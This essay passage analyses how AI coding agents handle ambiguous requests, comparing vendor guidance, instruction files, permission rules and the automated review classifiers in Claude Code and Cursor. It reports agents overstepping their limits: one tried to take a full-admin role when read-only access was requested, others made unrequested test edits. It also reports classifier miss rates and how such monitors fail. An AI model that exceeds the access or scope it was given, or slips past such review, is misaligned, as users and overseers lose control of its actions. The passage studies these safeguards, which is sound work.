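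OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* describes the opposite fault in the newest models. When the user's intent is unclear, GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation. The guide suggests having the model make "reasonable, reversible assumptions", state them and continue. The model should stop if the scope changes significantly, if it is blocked, if the user has a decision to make, or before anything destructive or irreversible. Unlike the advice for GPT-5, this limits assumptions to ones the user can reverse and gives the agent several reasons to ask.

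Anthropic and OpenAI now give similar advice about irreversible actions, but their sample prompts still differ on what an agent should do when the user has only asked a question. OpenAI tells the model that if it would end with a plan or a suggested next step, it should carry that out itself, provided it has authorization. Unlike Anthropic's prompt, OpenAI's has no separate exception for questions. After explaining the login failure, an agent might end with "I can update the test if you like". That is a good ending under Anthropic's exception, but under OpenAI's prompt it is right only if the agent concludes that the programmer's question did not authorize an edit.

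### The Model Spec and the constitution

Both companies also publish general principles for their models. OpenAI publishes its principles in the Model Spec and added two for agents in September 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* compares the agent to a consultant working under an agreed scope of work. The agent may act only with the user's explicit or implicit agreement about the actions, intermediate goals and costs involved. It should also prefer reversible approaches, cause little disruption, and tell the user about irreversible actions.

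OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) separates misreading what the user wants from making mistakes while carrying it out. To avoid misreadings, the agent should consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals and ask clarifying questions as appropriate. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* added that agents must often fill in details on their own while carefully controlling side effects. OpenAI's summary of the August 2026 update mentions no change to these principles.

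Implicit agreement is the difficult part. Someone who says "Fix the login test" has implicitly agreed to editing the test or the code behind it. "Why does the login test fail?" implies the same agreement from some people but not others, and under the principle, the agent has to judge.

Anthropic relies more openly on judgement. According to *Claude's new constitution*, it wants the constitution to be both a statement of ideals and training material. It explains the reasons for the behaviour it wants so that Claude can apply broad principles in situations that no rule anticipated. Ambiguous requests often create such situations, because no list of phrases could separate all the questions meant as orders from those that are not.

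Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* in training, so the document is better evidence of the company's intent than a marketing page would be, but it doesn't show that the training worked. It covers the general-access Claude models, and some models for specialized uses don't fully fit it.

### What each product control decides

Instructions to a model only influence what it does. Anthropic makes this explicit about a sample instruction for agents that handle payments, which "guides Claude and doesn't enforce anything". Anthropic therefore recommends that a person also approve each use of any tool that can move money. Coding products combine instructions with controls of several kinds:

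| Control | What it decides | Effect when a user asks why the login test fails |
|---|---|---|
| Plan mode | Whether the agent may edit before the user accepts a plan | The agent can explain and propose, but not edit |
| Question tool | How the agent can ask, but not when | The agent can ask about the redirect, if it thinks to |
| Project instruction file | What the agent should know or do in every session | Can state that a question never calls for an edit |
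| Permission rules | Which actions run, need approval or are forbidden | An edit goes ahead if the rules allow it |
| Automated review | Whether a particular risky action goes ahead | In Claude Code, ordinary edits skip the review |

Plan mode protects a programmer even if the agent misreads the question, because the agent has to wait before editing. But it also delays an edit the programmer has clearly requested.

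A project instruction file is a text file of conventions and preferences, usually named CLAUDE.md for Claude Code and AGENTS.md for Codex. Codex reads such files from the top folder of the project down to the current one, and instructions in deeper folders override earlier ones. OpenAI says it trained the model to follow these instructions closely. The files suit lasting preferences, such as how the team names its tests, but not what the programmer wants today.

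Anthropic's *Best practices* warns that Claude ignores rules in instruction files that are too long, and advises users to delete any line that can be removed without causing mistakes. OpenAI warned that vague or conflicting rules in these files cause trouble for GPT-5. If a team writes both "always fix failing tests" and "never edit without asking", the agent has to decide which applies.

The design of a question tool affects when an answer arrives. If the developer supplies a suitable tool, GPT-6.2 can send a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the reply. Under the sample instruction for Fable 5.1, the agent finishes all the independent work first and then asks any necessary question at the end of its turn. If the independent work takes 30 minutes and the programmer takes 20 minutes to reply, asking at the start instead of the end saves 20 minutes, because the answer arrives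 before the agent needs it. Waiting to ask makes more sense if the work might answer the question, or if several questions can go into one message.

### Automated review in Claude Code and Cursor

On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans, except where users or administrators had chosen another setting. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on those plans.

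Actions that only read information, and edits inside the project, go ahead without review. For most other actions, a classifier compares the agent's next action with what the user has said. Its input includes the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those can't influence its decision. A quick first check is biased towards blocking, and a slower one re-examines whatever the first flags. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

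In one case at Anthropic, an employee asked for read-only access to billing information, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control. The classifier blocked the attempt because the role gave far more access than the employee had requested.

Anthropic tested an earlier version of the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees' agents, and it wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent. It also let through 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, "Clean up the PR" (a pull request) doesn't authorize an agent to overwrite the code's shared history.

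Cursor's equivalent, Auto-review, is the default for new users. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe a classifier that is more cautious when the security stakes are higher. Unlike Anthropic's classifier, it can open files in the project. This helps it judge commands such as "run this script", whose safety depends on the script's contents.

The classifier blocks about 4 per cent of the actions it reviews, and about 7 per cent of chats include at least one interruption. Gomes and McPeak explain that the agent often responds to a block by finding a safer route without involving the user. How often this happens can't be worked out from the two percentages without knowing how many actions are reviewed per chat. With ten independent reviews in each chat, about 34 per cent of chats would contain a block, so most blocks would not lead to an interruption. With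 two reviews, only about 8 per cent would contain one, and nearly every block could interrupt the user. Cursor also doesn't report how often the classifier allows risky or unwanted actions.

### Harmless edits that the user did not want

A check for dangerous actions does not establish whether the user wanted a harmless one. If an agent answers the login question by rewriting the test, it deletes nothing, exposes no secrets and affects nobody else's work, so even a perfect check would allow it. But the programmer may have wanted the old redirect back, or time to think first.

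Anthropic's and Cursor's classifiers don't only look for danger. They also compare an action with the user's request, and the billing case shows why this helps. But the comparison doesn't catch most unwanted edits, because Claude Code exempts edits inside the project and Cursor's classifier is lenient by design when little is at stake.

Anthropic could extend the review to ordinary edits, but the classifier would probably make errors more often than it did in Anthropic's evaluation. A dangerous command often looks suspicious in itself, whereas an unwanted edit to a test looks exactly like a wanted one. The classifier would have to rely entirely on judging whether the user had consented, and most of its mistakes already come from that judgment. If the error rates Anthropic measured still applied and 10 in every 1,000 edits were unwanted, the classifier would block about eight of the unwanted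 edits and four of the 990 wanted ones, which would be a good trade-off.

Another reply is that people who no longer approve every command have more attention left for plans and goals. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork* similarly argues that users of the company's office assistant spend less time checking steps and more time deciding what the work should be. This is plausible, since Claude Code users reject plans far more often than commands. But nobody has shown that people review plans more carefully after switching to auto mode.

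The time saved may go into reviewing extra pull requests. Anthropic reports that people on company plans who use auto mode produce about 25 per cent more of them, though users who were already more productive may also have been quicker to adopt it. Longer runs also contain more guesses. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026) notes that more work brings more unknowns, and an agent that meets an unknown has to act on its best guess of what the user wants.

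Automated review also removes an accidental safeguard. Under manual approval, a programmer who asked only for an explanation would see a request to edit the test and could refuse it. In auto mode, the edit happens without the programmer being asked. Anthropic's evidence suggests that auto mode stops more dangerous commands, but it also makes the model's restraint more important for harmless ones.

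### One default for everyone or several

A single default is easy to learn. If an agent always answers "why" questions without editing, programmers soon learn to say "fix it" when they want a fix. An agent that responds to the same question with an edit one day and an explanation the next, because it has revised its estimate of the user, may be right more often but is harder to rely on. Anthropic prefers judgement, but acknowledges in its announcement of the constitution that specific rules can make a model's actions more predictable.

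The drawback is that people want different things. Suppose a quarter of the programmers who ask why a test fails want it fixed 90 per cent of the time, and the rest want it fixed 10 per cent of the time. With the illustrative utilities from the login example, the best single default is to ask everyone before editing, which is worth 0.835 on average. An agent told which group each programmer was in could edit for the first group, only explain to the second, and average 0.935. If it had to guess the group, it would need to guess correctly about 84 per cent of the time to do better than asking everyone.

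Programmers can state their preference once, in a setting or an instruction file, so that the agent doesn't have to guess it. The stated preference would still be wrong some of the time, since the same person may want an explanation before a release and a quick fix the day after.

Makers have gone further in varying initiative by task and by how easily an action can be undone. The Fable 5.1 guide distinguishes between questions and requests, and between pair programming and unattended jobs. OpenAI advises developers to keep words like "always" and "never" for rules that must always hold, such as safety rules, and to write decision rules for matters of judgement, such as when to ask for clarification. A workable combination could be to fix the rules that programmers most need to rely on, such as not editing in response to a plain question, and to let the agent judge whether to ask the user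 to choose between numbered pages and a "Load more" button.

It seems safer for an agent to vary its initiative according to how reversible an action is than according to its impression of the user, because it can often check whether a file is under version control but can't look up what the programmer wants today. This works only if the agent makes that check and acts on the result. In UnderSpecBench, agents acted almost as often when the request described a shared or live system as when it described a contained one.

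Defaults often affect people who didn't choose them. A developer who builds a product on Claude can select either of Anthropic's opposite instructions without telling the programmers who will use the product. If a programmer asks why the login test fails and then finds the test rewritten, they can't easily tell whether the model misread the question or followed an instruction to act.
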